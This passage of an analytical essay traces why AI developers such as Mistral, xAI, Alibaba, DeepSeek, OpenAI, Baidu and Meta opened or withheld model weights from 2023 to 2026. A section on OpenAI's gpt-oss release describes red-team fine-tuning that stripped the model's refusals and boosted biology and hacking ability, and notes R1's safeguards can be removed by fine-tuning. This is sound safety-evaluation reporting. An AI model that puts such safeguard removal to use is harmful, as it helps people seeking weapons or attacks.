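Neuron Makers attributes Mistral's decision to keep its best model closed to training costs that free downloads don't recover. This is probably right, although it is an inference and Mistral isn't quoted as saying it. But Mistral was not running out of money, since it had raised $415 million two months earlier. Microsoft's €15 million investment was only about 4% of that. The more valuable part of the deal was probably access to Microsoft's cloud customers, who would have had less reason to pay for a model they could download for free. Mistral seems to have been preparing to earn the revenue its investors would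 eventually expect.

The pattern doesn't explain why Mistral later resumed publishing the weights of large models. European demand may be part of the reason. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, led a €1.7 billion investment in Mistral in September 2025. European governments and companies that worry about depending on American AI have a reason to pay for a model with open weights, because they can keep running it if the supplier changes its terms or gets a new owner.

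Mistral probably did not close Mistral Large for safety reasons. If it had thought its 2024 model too dangerous to release, it would have had trouble justifying its later release of other large models.

### xAI opens old models and misses its date

In March 2024, within weeks of Musk suing OpenAI, his company xAI released the weights and architecture of Grok-1, a model with 314 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 (*Open Release of Grok-1*, 2024). The released version had finished its initial training in October 2023 and lacked the further training that makes a chatbot useful in conversation. xAI did not release the training data. Verdict reported the release alongside Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become "a closed-source, maximum-profit company".

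Grok-1 was too large for a home computer and wasn't ready for conversation, so it was poorly suited to winning users for a new company. Its release was more useful as a reply to anyone who asked whether Musk's company did what he was demanding of OpenAI. The timing fits that motive, but no internal documents confirm it.

xAI attached more conditions to its next release. When it published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, it replaced Apache 2.0 with its own Grok 2 Community License, according to People Matters. An engineer quoted by Deccan Chronicle described the licence as "custom with some anti-competitive terms". Musk called Grok 2.5 "our best model last year", so by his own account xAI was giving away a model that it had already replaced.

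Elon Musk had promised to open Grok 3 around February 2026, but xAI missed that date. At the trial of his lawsuit that spring, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked whether xAI had made its advanced versions of Grok open source. "No, but it will," Musk answered, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* shows that developers were still asking in July where Grok 3 was. It was still closed 17 months after its launch, whereas xAI had released Grok-1 five months after its initial training ended.

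xAI's choices look more like an attempt to stop rivals from building on its work than a response to revenue, since it released only superseded models and restricted what competitors could do with the second one. Revenue doesn't explain these choices well because, under the pattern, a newcomer that still lacks users should give more away, and xAI was giving away less. Musk conceded at the trial that xAI had a "very small market share", as reported in The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*.

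Musk said in court that xAI would publish its best models. He could have argued on safety grounds that they were too powerful to publish, but he didn't in the reported exchange. Savitt had just reminded him that he once answered "Yup" when Sutskever proposed sharing less as AI advanced, and then brought up a 2023 letter Musk had signed, which called for a pause in training giant models.

### Alibaba opens its best model and sends a bill

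Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released many of its Qwen language models for free but kept the strongest, sold under the name Max, on its own servers. It never had an early period in which it released everything. Alibaba Cloud counted more than 300 million downloads of the free models when it released the Qwen3 family in 2025. By August 2026 the company was claiming more than 3 billion, according to eWeek (2026).

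In spring 2026, Alibaba began withholding more of its models from open release. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 among its February releases. In April, the largest downloadable version of Qwen3.6 had 35 billion parameters, and Qwen3.6-Plus was available only through Alibaba's cloud. The next model, Qwen3.7, was also closed, according to *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, a July 2026 analysis in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian security think tank. Up to that point, Alibaba fit the pattern of opening early models and closing the best ones.

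On 19 July Alibaba announced that Qwen3.8 would be open. The next day, Constantin (2026) noted in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* that the company had published neither test results nor weights to support its claims. Alibaba released the weights on 12 August, making Qwen3.8 the first Max-class model that anyone could download.

Alibaba still reserved some features for paying customers. According to the Qwen team, the downloadable version handles only text and always reasons at length before answering. The hosted version also accepts images, can answer without the reasoning step, and has built-in tools. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that Alibaba didn't disclose the training data or methods.

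The licence also requires a company that sells access to the model, or builds it into certain AI work assistants, to reach a separate agreement with Alibaba once its total revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months. A bank of any size can use the model internally for free, but a cloud company with $200 million of revenue can't sell access to it without negotiating first. eWeek's article describes the exemption for internal use, so it overstates the terms when it concludes that "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll".

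Five days before the release, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask large users for a share of their revenue. The report cited two people familiar with the plans, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *跟进Kimi K3分成模式，消息称阿里巴巴拟向开源模型大客户收费* (2026). Until then, Alibaba had charged developers only when it hosted a model itself, and most of its open models were free to run elsewhere. The new approach followed that of the start-up Moonshot, whose licence for Kimi K3 requires a commercial agreement from anyone who sells the model as a service and has more than $20 million in annual sales.

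### Why a licence can work for a very large model

Stability AI and Alibaba both published weights and asked successful businesses to pay, but Alibaba has a much better chance of collecting. Stability AI's model ran on a laptop, and the company couldn't see who was using it. Alibaba's model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which take up 4.8 terabytes at two bytes each, almost 14 times as much as GPT-3. Few organizations can run a model that large. Those that sell it to the public are mostly cloud companies, which advertise the models they offer and have a lot to lose from a lawsuit.

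This kind of licence also suits a company that is short of chips. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that US export controls pushed Chinese developers to release their models openly, because they couldn't buy enough of the best chips and relied on foreign cloud companies to run their models for users. This made the models popular abroad, but the cloud companies collected the payments. A revenue share would give the developers some of that money. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) reports that Moonshot was in early-stage talks seeking up to 30% of what the three companies earned from K3.

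Revenue is therefore a weaker reason for Alibaba to withhold weights than it was for OpenAI in 2020, because Alibaba can publish a model and still hope the companies that host it will pay, if they respect the licence.

This explains how Alibaba could afford to open Qwen3.8, but not why it changed course in July. The Strategist suggests the likely reason was President Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai that month, which endorsed "open source and openness" in AI. The timing fits, but the slogan dates from 2017 and covers research, data and software as well as models. A statement from the same conference told governments to respect companies' choices on matters such as intellectual property. Moonshot had also just released K3, so if Alibaba had kept Qwen3.8 closed, developers could have chosen an open model of similar quality from a domestic rival. Xi's speech may have influenced the timing, but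 it can't explain the revenue clause, which follows Moonshot's example.

### Were Chinese developers closing in 2026?

In April, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that Chinese developers were giving up on open release. Its evidence included Alibaba's closed models from that spring and GLM-5-Turbo, which the start-up Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) had kept closed. It attributed the change to the fact that "teams training Chinese AI models need to make money". Chinese companies had far less to spend than American ones. Investors from the Gulf states, for example, had put about $100 million into the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic.

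MiniMax fits the pattern best. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and launched its M2.7 model on 18 March without releasing the weights, a first for the company, according to CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades*. A newly listed company has shareholders who expect sales. MiniMax later let users run M2.7 on their own machines, but BestHub reports that the licence forbids commercial use without the company's written permission.

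By the summer, the claim that these companies were withholding their weights looked much weaker. Z.ai had released a large open model in June. According to Zhang (2026), *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, a report in the state-run Global Times, MiniMax and Alibaba each announced at the beginning of August that they would open another new model. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models that month on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight.

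The claim that licences were becoming more restrictive holds up better, though not for every model.

| Model | Released | Who can use it commercially without a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | March 2026, at first without weights | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | Summer 2026 | Everyone except sellers of the model as a service with over $20 million in annual sales |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4 trillion parameters | 12 August 2026 | Everyone except providers of model services and certain work assistants with over $50 million in annual revenue |
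| Qwen3.8, 27 billion parameters | 14 August 2026 | Everyone, under Apache 2.0 |

Moonshot's terms changed the most clearly. BestHub reports that under the earlier Kimi K2.5 licence, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue only had to display the model's name prominently. With K3, a company selling the model as a service needs a commercial agreement once revenue reaches $20 million a year, a twelfth of the earlier revenue threshold. Alibaba's change is harder to classify. Its Max licence is stricter than Apache 2.0, but Alibaba had not released the weights of earlier Max models at all, so developers gained access.

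ChinaTalk was therefore right that Chinese developers needed money, but wrong to expect them to get it mainly by closing their models. Some of the developers' own staff had made the same assumption. According to the article in The Strategist, technicians at Moonshot said in May that their research team favoured open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model.

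The same article includes the closest thing to a safety argument from any of these Chinese companies. In May 2025, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie wrote in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily that China's AI industry should treat open and closed models as "two legs" that together would develop the industry and safeguard national security. He was describing what the country needed and didn't say that any particular model was too dangerous to release.

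## DeepSeek's R1 and the return to open weights at OpenAI, Baidu and Moonshot, 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released the weights of R1 for free. The model rivalled one of OpenAI's best commercial models, and its release did more than any other to make publishing weights normal. Within six months Baidu and Moonshot had published the weights of their own large models, and OpenAI had promised to do the same. Chinese developers spent much of 2026 working out what to charge for models whose weights they had already published.

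### What DeepSeek gave away

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before answering. The company published the model's weights and a technical report, and said R1 performed on par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). It also released six smaller models that it had trained on R1's answers, and said two of them performed on par with o1-mini, OpenAI's cheaper version of o1.

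*DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, points out that DeepSeek had published weights before, but under its own licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model. It also allowed customers to train their own models on R1's answers, whereas OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use its models' answers to train competing models.

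DeepSeek explained its method too. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how the model attempts each mathematics or programming question 16 times while a program checks the answers, so nobody has to write out worked solutions. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. Each attempt's score is its distance from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, for example, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An early version trained only this way went from 15.6% to 77.9% on an American mathematics competition. OpenAI had kept its method for o1 secret and hidden the model's full reasoning from users, so the paper gave competitors an idea they could not get from OpenAI.

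DeepSeek didn't publish R1's training data, and the OSAI Index (2025) lists no datasheet describing it, so R1 is open-weight but not open-source AI in the strict sense. Without the data, outsiders also can't settle whether DeepSeek deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages they collected included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but they deny adding such text on purpose. Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, mentions indications that DeepSeek used o1's outputs to start R1's reasoning training. If it did, keeping o1's weights private didn't stop a rival from training on its outputs.

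In an expanded version of the paper, Guo and colleagues accept that people could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, or remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. They rate its safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when DeepSeek's separate filtering system is running. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without that filter.

R1 weakened two arguments for keeping models closed. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 had protected a technical lead, much of which was now gone. The safety argument for withholding any model less capable than R1 was also weaker, because people seeking to misuse a model could download R1 instead. Investors noticed the commercial threat first. DeepSeek's free chatbot, which the company said it had built at a fraction of the usual cost, set off a worldwide fall in technology shares, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang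 Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity.

### Liang Wenfeng's reasons

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained his policy on open source before R1 made him famous. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a journalist pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both started open and then closed, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang answered. He thought secrecy offered only temporary protection, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up. In his view, DeepSeek's lasting advantage was a team that kept having new ideas. He said researchers enjoyed seeing others build on their work, and called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one".

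OpenAI's founders had also valued openness partly because it attracted researchers, but they needed openness less once they had to raise more money from investors. In 2024 Liang didn't need outside investors because High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek. He told the interviewer that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that bans on shipping advanced chips to China were. In March 2025, Nover's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Liang was reluctant to accept outside money that might change DeepSeek's openness.

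He did accept it in 2026. A transcript of his four-hour meeting with investors in May leaked in July. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, an article for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, report that institutions taking part in the investment confirmed the transcript's contents. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns, however, that speech-recognition software produced the text, that names and figures may be wrong, and that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. The transcript is better evidence than an interview because Liang was speaking privately, but he was also trying to raise money from his audience.

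He told them that publishing weights doesn't reduce DeepSeek's income, because DeepSeek charges so little. It sets its API prices so that new servers pay for themselves in about ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. He argued, roughly, that a less efficient company can't match those prices even with its own copy of the model. If, for example, a batch of requests costs DeepSeek $1 to answer and costs the other company $20, the other company can't compete when DeepSeek charges $6. If DeepSeek charged $100, the other company could undercut it using DeepSeek's weights.

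The sixfold figure agrees with an earlier calculation. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites DeepSeek's February 2025 analysis, which put R1's theoretical API income at $562,027 a day, 545% above cost, assuming every user paid full price. The twentyfold cost for other companies is harder to believe. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) points out that customers can already use Chinese models through hosting companies in the United States. Some customers may be willing to pay more to keep their data out of China. But Liang is right on his main point, that a company has less to lose from open weights if it doesn't depend on high prices.

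Liang also said that DeepSeek would not publish a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself, according to 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026). 刘 (2026) reports in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* that Liang said DeepSeek's strongest models would most likely stay open, a slightly weaker commitment than his 2024 promise. Outside investors will find it hard to force a change in this policy, because Liang himself contributed about 20 billion of the roughly 51 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised.

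### OpenAI's reversal, January to August 2025

On 31 January, eleven days after R1's release, Altman answered a Reddit question about releasing weights. He wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history here" and needed a different open-source strategy, as Tech Brew's *OpenAI is rethinking its open-weights strategy* reports. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy wasn't the company's highest priority. He conceded that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead.

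OpenAI had been arguing nearly the opposite. Goldman recalls that one of its reasons for not releasing open models was that Chinese companies would use them to improve their own. In a statement that same January, OpenAI stressed working with the US government to protect the most capable models from "adversaries and competitors". R1 gave OpenAI more reason to worry about Chinese rivals, so that worry can't explain why it became more open.

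On 31 March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model in the coming months. The company announced the same day that it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Naveen Rao, an executive at the data company Databricks, told Goldman that OpenAI was missing out on customers who couldn't use its API, such as a bank that won't send its data outside or a factory whose machines aren't online. He predicted that the model would be big but not too big, because OpenAI couldn't let it compete with the company's paid products. Altman also mocked the user limit in the licence for Meta's Llama models.

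OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, gave a political reason, writing that open models spread democratic principles, while closed ones protect "America's strategic advantage" and prevent misuse. Rao thought the company was "talking out of both sides". Lehane's two claims are compatible if OpenAI opens only models well behind its best, which it later did.

OpenAI then delayed the release twice. It had planned to publish the model by the end of June, but Altman said that month that the researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. On 11 July he postponed it again, writing on X that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas because it couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

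### A useful model with few secrets in it

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August. The larger one runs on a single high-end graphics chip and the smaller one on a good laptop. OpenAI published both under the Apache 2.0 licence and added a short usage policy.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public, MIT licence | Public, Apache 2.0 licence |
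| Parameters | 671 billion, of which 37 billion work on each token | 117 billion, of which 5 billion work on each token |
| Training method | Described in detail | Described in outline |
| Training data | Not published | Not published |
| Position in the company's range | Its best model | Close to o4-mini, a smaller paid model |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the number of layers, the design of each layer, the type of chip and the computing time, which was 2.1 million chip-hours for the larger model. OpenAI had refused to disclose such details about GPT-4 two years earlier, citing competition and safety. The model card describes the training data only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, programming and general knowledge.

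OpenAI could publish the design because little of it was secret. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, observed that OpenAI had used only publicly known components. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) also quotes Aleksa Gordic, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought OpenAI had managed to "remove any risk to their core business" while still giving developers something useful. OpenAI launched GPT-5, its new paid model, two days after releasing the open model.

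Brockman called the open models "complementary" to OpenAI's other products. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States". That fitted the US government's AI Action Plan, published two weeks earlier, but OpenAI had announced that it would release the models almost four months before the plan was published.

Goldman noticed that OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's models on ordinary benchmarks, leaving that to outsiders, but compared it with Chinese models in its tests of dangerous abilities. A similar score from a Chinese model would have made gpt-oss look less impressive on the ordinary benchmarks, but in the tests of dangerous abilities it made gpt-oss look safer to release.

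In October 2025 OpenAI also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. They check text against a content policy written by the user. They are tools for moderators, and they compete even less with OpenAI's paid models than gpt-oss does.

### Making the model as dangerous as possible

Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss-120b. Developers usually test whether an open model refuses harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch, and then modified the model as such an attacker might.

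OpenAI's researchers first rewarded a copy of the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and its general abilities remained intact. They then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking, and gave it tools such as a web browser. OpenAI kept these altered versions private.

The researchers compared them with o3, a more capable OpenAI model available only through the company's products and API. In biology they also compared them with three Chinese open-weight models: an updated R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Many of the biology questions involved harmless tasks, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, but they tested skills someone making a biological weapon would need.

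| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | About the same | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
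| Four biology tests with the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points better than R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | 3 points worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | Neither succeeded unaided | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. The hacking training made little difference. The original model had never refused hacking tasks, and it mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology collections in the training data, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. That result is discouraging for anyone hoping to make open models safe by filtering their training data.

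OpenAI drew one conclusion about absolute risk and another about marginal risk. It rates a model's biological risk as "High" if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An internal safety group decided that even the altered gpt-oss fell short of this level, as o3 had. (OpenAI had begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in July.) On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss, so OpenAI concluded that the new release would add little marginal risk, since someone looking for dangerous help would gain little from it.

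In the comparison, OpenAI gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, so an attacker could probably get more capability out of the Chinese models than their scores suggest. This makes the finding of low marginal risk more convincing.

The models OpenAI used for comparison also changed during testing. At first OpenAI relied mainly on the updated R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out in July, partway through the testing. After adding them, OpenAI concluded that these models were so advanced that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of biological ability available in open models. Two Chinese companies had in effect made it easier for OpenAI to justify its release, and the next developer can now justify a release by comparing its model with gpt-oss.

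Bengio and colleagues object to marginal-risk reasoning on these grounds. Wallace and colleagues share the concern and recommend also considering absolute risk, as OpenAI did here.

SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang checked the method as outside experts and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that the experts had marked as most urgent. But no such test can rule out that a cleverer attacker would do better. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools.

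### Did the test decide anything?

By March 2025, OpenAI had decided to release an open model, and the reasons people discussed were customers, developers and DeepSeek. Altman promised at the time to test the model before releasing it, and Wallace and colleagues write that their results "contributed to" the decision to go ahead. In principle, a bad result could have stopped the release or forced OpenAI to choose a weaker model.

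OpenAI had good reason to expect the model to pass the test. It had chosen a model weaker than o3, which it had already judged to be below the High level. The model had also been through a lot of similar training, so the researchers didn't expect a little more to change its general abilities much. The test was still worth running, because OpenAI might have been wrong and could not have recalled the weights after release.

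The models OpenAI didn't release are stronger evidence against safety as the main motive. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private even after BLOOM had made the added danger of releasing them small, and it released no newer language model's weights until R1 had threatened its standing with developers. The danger of releasing an older model had been falling for years, but competitive pressure rose sharply in January 2025.

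Competition therefore explains much better than safety why OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025. Altman had already suggested in 2022 that the company release a model to discourage rivals. Safety affected how OpenAI released the model. The company ran an unusually demanding test and published the results. If Altman's explanation in July was sincere, safety was also why OpenAI delayed the release by several weeks while Chinese competitors were releasing new models.

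### Baidu and Moonshot change course

Baidu, the Chinese search company, reversed its policy faster than OpenAI did. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had been China's best-known defender of closed models. In April 2024 he told a developer conference that open models would fall further and further behind. Baidu sold access to its Ernie models and charged for the best version of its chatbot.

On 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after R1's release, Baidu announced that it would publish the weights of its next models, Ernie 4.5, from 30 June. It also made its chatbot free. On a call with investors a few days later, Li said Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that opening its best models could greatly help adoption. Baidu released ten models under Apache 2.0 on the planned date.

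Public explanations are usually weak evidence, but Li's is fairly convincing because he credited a competitor with proving him wrong. It also fits the timing, since a free rival had made Baidu's models harder to sell, while nothing had made them less dangerous.

Moonshot had become known for its chatbot Kimi, which lost ground to DeepSeek's free app in early 2025. On 11 July, the day Altman announced a second delay to OpenAI's open-weight model, Moonshot published Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, under a lightly modified MIT licence. It had released smaller open models earlier that year, but K2 was its flagship. Moonshot could hope that attracting developers would make up for some of the attention it had lost among ordinary users.

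李 and 温 report that Liang said Z.ai felt forced to publish its models, while DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start. He was criticizing a rival in front of investors, but "forced" is a fair description of Baidu, whose chief executive had argued against open models less than a year before.

### Why so many Chinese developers published their weights

The wish to catch up best explains Baidu's and Moonshot's decisions. Both had fallen behind a competitor that gave its model away, and both responded by doing the same. It explains DeepSeek's decision less well, because DeepSeek was already publishing weights when it had few users and, by Liang's account, little interest in keeping them. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek put so little effort into its consumer products that it once considered shutting them down.

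Some foreign customers don't trust Chinese companies with their data, which gives Chinese developers a reason to publish weights that doesn't apply to OpenAI. An American bank that won't send its records to China can run R1 on its own machines. According to Fortune, most users would rather pay someone else to run a model than buy the chips and maintain it themselves. But under the MIT licence, DeepSeek earns nothing whether the bank runs R1 itself or pays an American host. Distrust helps explain how Chinese models became popular abroad, but not how their developers expected to profit from this in 2025. It also explains little about Baidu, which does most of its business in China.

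A company with too few chips to serve every customer gives up less by publishing its weights and letting other companies serve some of those customers. Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American companies have, according to 虎嗅网. The shortage removes an objection to publishing weights but isn't a reason to publish them, since a company short of chips could also keep its model closed and raise prices. Liang thinks DeepSeek could have done that, and 李 and 温 quote him as saying that customers would use about as much if the price doubled.

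That forgone income is the best evidence that Liang acts from conviction. He gave much the same reasons in 2024, when hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of him, and in 2026, when DeepSeek was worth more than 300 billion yuan. Between those dates he kept publishing DeepSeek's models under a licence that earns the company nothing when other companies host them. He also sees a business advantage in restraint, because he believes that any company trying to keep all the profits of AI for itself will fail, so he hasn't yet had to choose between conviction and self-interest. Safety seems to have played no part in his reasoning, as ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of advanced AI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

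The Chinese government's influence is the hardest to measure. Premier Li Qiang consulted Liang and other guests about government policy on 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out. A national AI investment fund later supplied about 2% of DeepSeek's new money. Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", as translated in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026). ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, given how much power the Communist Party has over a company of DeepSeek's size. But Liang had ruled out closed models six months before he met the premier, and Baidu changed its policy soon after a competitor's success. Official approval therefore explains why Chinese companies stayed open better than it explains why they first became open.

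## Meta's opening, closing and reopening of its models, 2022–2026

Liang Wenfeng argued that DeepSeek could afford to publish its weights because it charged so little for access. Mark Zuckerberg argued more simply that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had no model sales to lose because it earned its money from advertising. Meta gave away its best language models from 2023 to 2025, kept its best model closed in April 2026, and published the weights of a later version that October. Its chief executive and main source of income stayed the same throughout, which makes it easier to see what else changed.

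### Research access and a leak

In May 2022 Meta's researchers announced OPT, an imitation of GPT-3 with the same 175 billion parameters, built so that outsiders could study such a model. Anyone could download the smaller versions, but researchers had to apply for the largest, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta also published its engineers' logbook of crashes and restarts during training, practical knowledge that companies usually keep private.

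Six months later Meta released Galactica, a model that was trained on scientific papers and could summarise research and write articles. Users soon got it to produce confident nonsense with invented references, and Meta took down the public demo after three days but left the weights available. Meta was probably reacting to embarrassment. If it had mainly feared misuse, it would have had more reason to withdraw the weights than the demo, because it could monitor only the demo.

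Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four models, in February 2023. Its researchers reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size. They listed the sources of the training data, and Meta again required outside researchers to apply for the weights. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread over file-sharing networks. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted them, with little effect.

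The leak made a later open release easier to justify, because people seeking to misuse a model of this quality already had one. It also showed Meta that outsiders would build on its work. Within weeks, programmers were running the smallest model on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had turned it into a passable chatbot for under $600. In a memo that leaked that May, a Google engineer wrote that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". This was his own opinion, not Google's, but he was writing for colleagues and had no reason to flatter a competitor.

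### Llama 2 and a licence aimed at rivals

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for free to anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses. Two terms protected Meta from competitors. The licence didn't cover companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which excluded only a handful, mostly other technology giants. It also forbade using Llama 2's answers to improve other language models. A separate policy banned uses such as making weapons.

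In the same release, Meta disclosed less about its training data. Its LLaMA paper had named a collection that included pirated books, and earlier in July several writers, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over it. The Llama 2 paper said only that the data came from publicly available sources. Meta's researchers had probably written most of the paper before the lawsuit, but the legal risk was easy to foresee. That risk would explain why the paper didn't name its sources, and so would competition, but fear of misuse would not.

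Safety did affect one part of the release. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because its staff hadn't had time to test it for harmful behaviour, but released the larger 70-billion-parameter version, which they had tested.

### Zuckerberg's case for giving models away

Zuckerberg explained his reasoning in a July 2024 essay published with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. He argued that open models were good for developers and the world, and gave four reasons they were good for Meta.

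Zuckerberg began by saying he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depend on Apple's phones. He complained that Apple's fees and rules had kept Meta from offering features it wanted to build.

Second, he argued that Meta gains when others build on its designs. Meta had earlier published its server designs, and suppliers standardised on them, which he said saved the company billions of dollars. Releasing a model can bring similar savings. If Meta spent $1 billion a year running Llama and outside programmers found a way to run it 10% more cheaply, Meta would save $100 million a year without paying for the research.

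Third, he thought the field was so competitive that publishing any one model wouldn't give away a lasting advantage. Liang made the same argument that month.

The fourth point was that Meta didn't sell access to its models, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue. This wasn't completely true even then. Zuckerberg had told investors in 2023 that cloud companies reselling Llama should pay Meta a share of the revenue, and a court filing unsealed in March 2025 described such agreements. But the sums were tiny compared with Meta's advertising income.

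The fourth point shows only that giving a model away costs Meta little. Llama was expensive to train, so Meta also needs to gain something from releasing it, and that gain depends on outsiders choosing to build on Llama. The argument weakens if another company, such as DeepSeek, gives away a better model, because Meta can then use that model without training its own, and programmers will improve DeepSeek's design for free instead of Meta's.

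Zuckerberg also defended open models on safety grounds. The Hugging Face post *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source* quotes his claim that they should be "significantly safer" because many people can examine them. He thought models should be judged by whether they help someone do more harm than they could with information from a search engine. He also argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep bad actors in check.

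Each part of this argument could fail. Meta might start selling access, developers might prefer another company's model, Meta might discover something worth keeping secret, or a model might become much more useful to a criminal than a search engine is. Zuckerberg had acknowledged the last possibility in an interview that April, when he said Meta would stop publishing if a change in a model's abilities made release irresponsible. By 2026 all four had happened to some extent.

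### Llama 4 and the letter of July 2025

The first sign of trouble was the disappointing reception of Llama 4. Zuckerberg had predicted in 2024 that Llama would come to lead the industry (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's R1. Developers found them weaker than the published scores suggested, and the version that had ranked near the top of a popular public leaderboard differed from the one people could download. Critics accused Meta of training on the test questions. "That's simply not true and we would never do that," a Meta executive replied (Fortune, 2026). Meta never released Behemoth, the largest of the Llama 4 models.

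Meta also withheld Llama 4 from the European Union. Its terms gave no rights to people and companies based there, because the models could process images and Meta objected to how European regulators handled such systems. This is the clearest case of government influence in the Llama years, and it made Meta less open only in that region.

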